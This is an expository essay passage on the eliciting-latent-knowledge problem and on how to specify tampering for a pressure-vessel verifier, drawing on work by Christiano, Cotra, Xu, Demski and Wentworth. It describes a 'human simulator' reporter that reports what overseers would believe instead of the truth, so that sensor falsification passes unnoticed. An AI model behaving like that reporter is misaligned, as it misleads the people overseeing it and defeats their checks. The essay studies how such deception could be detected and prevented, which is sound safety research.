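Engineers who write the world model by hand at least know which variable they mean by *p*, but a machine that learns its own model may not have such a variable. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and call it *ontology identification*. An ontology here is the set of things a person or machine uses to describe the world.

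They imagine that an AI and its human overseers each reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. The overseers' network might have a variable for a diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "out of the country". The AI's network might instead record what is at each point in space. The diamond's location is then a function of the AI's variables, and the overseers want to train a second program, the *reporter*, to compute that function.

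They can train the reporter only on cases whose answers they already know. Two quite different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The *direct translator* finds the diamond among the AI's variables. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the video.

For the pressure vessel, suppose the learned model tracks the gas in 10,000 small regions. A direct translator would average the pressures in the regions that make up the vessel, and a human simulator would work out what an engineer would infer from the gauge. Both would have given the right pressure whenever the gauge was sound. In world 2, after the command, the direct translator would report 10.3 bar and the human simulator 9.7. A tampering clause that used the human simulator's output as *p* would therefore permit the falsification.

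Christiano and colleagues look for penalties that would make training favour the direct translator:

- Penalising complicated reporters might help, since the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the larger and stranger the AI's network is, the more complicated translation becomes, and there is no obvious upper limit.
- Penalising slow reporters is more promising, because the direct translator can reuse reasoning the AI has already done. It fails if the human reasoning needed for the training cases is fairly easy to imitate.
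- A reporter that relies on the AI's final prediction of the video is suspicious, because the direct translator could take its answer from earlier steps. One could therefore penalise reporters for using the results of late steps.

With these penalties, training would favor the human simulator in fewer situations, but Christiano and colleagues do not claim that the penalties solve the problem.

People could also try to adopt the AI's network themselves. But the network that predicts best might have no counterpart to "diamond" or "robber", and then they could use it to predict the video and little else. Christiano and colleagues hope the true match between the two networks would be obvious once found, but they still want a description of how people would recognise it, whatever the AI's network looked like.

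Their standard is deliberately severe: a training method fails if they can think of one plausible case in which it would go wrong, however unlikely. They did not know whether ontology identification made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty. They think the question of whether a camera shows what is really in the room is philosophically clear enough, and that the hard part is finding the answer among the AI's variables.

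### Comparing one set of beliefs with another

Demski is less willing to take the human side for granted. In *ELK Thought Dump*, he considers the *radical interpreter*, an imaginary being who works out what a language means by comparing it directly with reality. Formalising this being would require choosing a mathematical form for reality, and the theory of meaning would then depend on that choice. He prefers to imagine an ordinary person, Alice, who judges whether Bob's beliefs are true. Alice can compare them only with her own beliefs, so her judgement may be wrong if those beliefs are wrong.

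An engineer who checks a world model is in Alice's position. They compare the model's value for *p* with a number from a gauge or a piston, and trust that number because of their other beliefs about gauges and pistons. Even if the two values agree, both could be wrong.

Demski also looks for a usable test of whether a reporter knows something. The philosopher Robert Nozick had proposed that a person knows a fact if it is true and the person believes it, would not believe it if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. An overseer cannot directly check whether the fact is true, so Demski suggests looking for a strong correlation between the fact and the report. He warns that a correlation found in training may not last once the system is in use.

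Correlation cannot show whether the gauge responds to the pressure in the vessel or the pressure at its port, because the two agree whenever the valve is open. A technician can find out with an intervention, by closing the valve and raising the pressure in the vessel. The gauge then keeps showing the pressure at its port. But the intervention does not establish which of the two pressures the gauge should show.

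Demski quotes the researcher John Wentworth, who thinks a solution may need to cover only actions that interfere with sensors, which he describes as things that "decouple observables from the parts of the world we're actually interested in". This definition of tampering is short and plausible, but it explicitly refers to people's interests.

### Confining intent to a few assumptions

None of these theories gives the verifier a way to choose *p* over *q* that works for every plant without human input. But consulting people's purposes once requires far fewer judgements than consulting them about every action. Suppose a controller has 12 commands and the plant can be in 1,000 distinguishable conditions. If a clause permits only "intended" changes to the gauge, people must judge each of the 12,000 combinations. If the clause instead requires the reading to stay within 0.1 bar of *p*, people choose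 only the variable and the tolerance, and the verifier can then classify all 12,000 combinations by itself.

For the vessel, the clause rests on assumptions of different kinds:

| Assumption | What people can do about it |
|---|---|
| The gauge should report the pressure in the vessel, not at its port | Write it down and let others dispute it |
| An error of 0.1 bar is acceptable | Compare it with the strength of the vessel |
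| *p* stands for the pressure in this vessel | Change the pressure in the vessel with the valve open and with it closed, and compare the results with the model's predictions |
| The standard has its stated value | Send it to an outside laboratory |

Intent remains in the choice of vessel. No experiment can confirm that choice, because it concerns what people want to protect, but it takes one line of the specification, which an inspector can read and disagree with. An informal notion of truth remains in the claim that *p* stands for the pressure in the vessel. People can test this claim, but every test uses another instrument, and the chain of tests ends in things they accept for the time being, as in the dispute over the experimenters' regress.

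So a definition can keep both intent and informal truth out of the verifier's calculation, but not out of the decision to trust the result. This helps more with a model written by hand than with a learned model, where the engineers may be unable to identify *p* and the list of assumptions has to include the reporter that computes *p*.

An assumption about *p* can also stop being true. Suppose the plant later fits a partition inside the vessel, and one side runs at 9.7 bar and the other at 10.3. "The pressure in the vessel" no longer refers to a single quantity, although the model's equations haven't changed and every gauge still passes its test on the piston. The specification therefore has to require rechecking what *p* stands for after any change to the vessel, and retesting a gauge after any change to that gauge.
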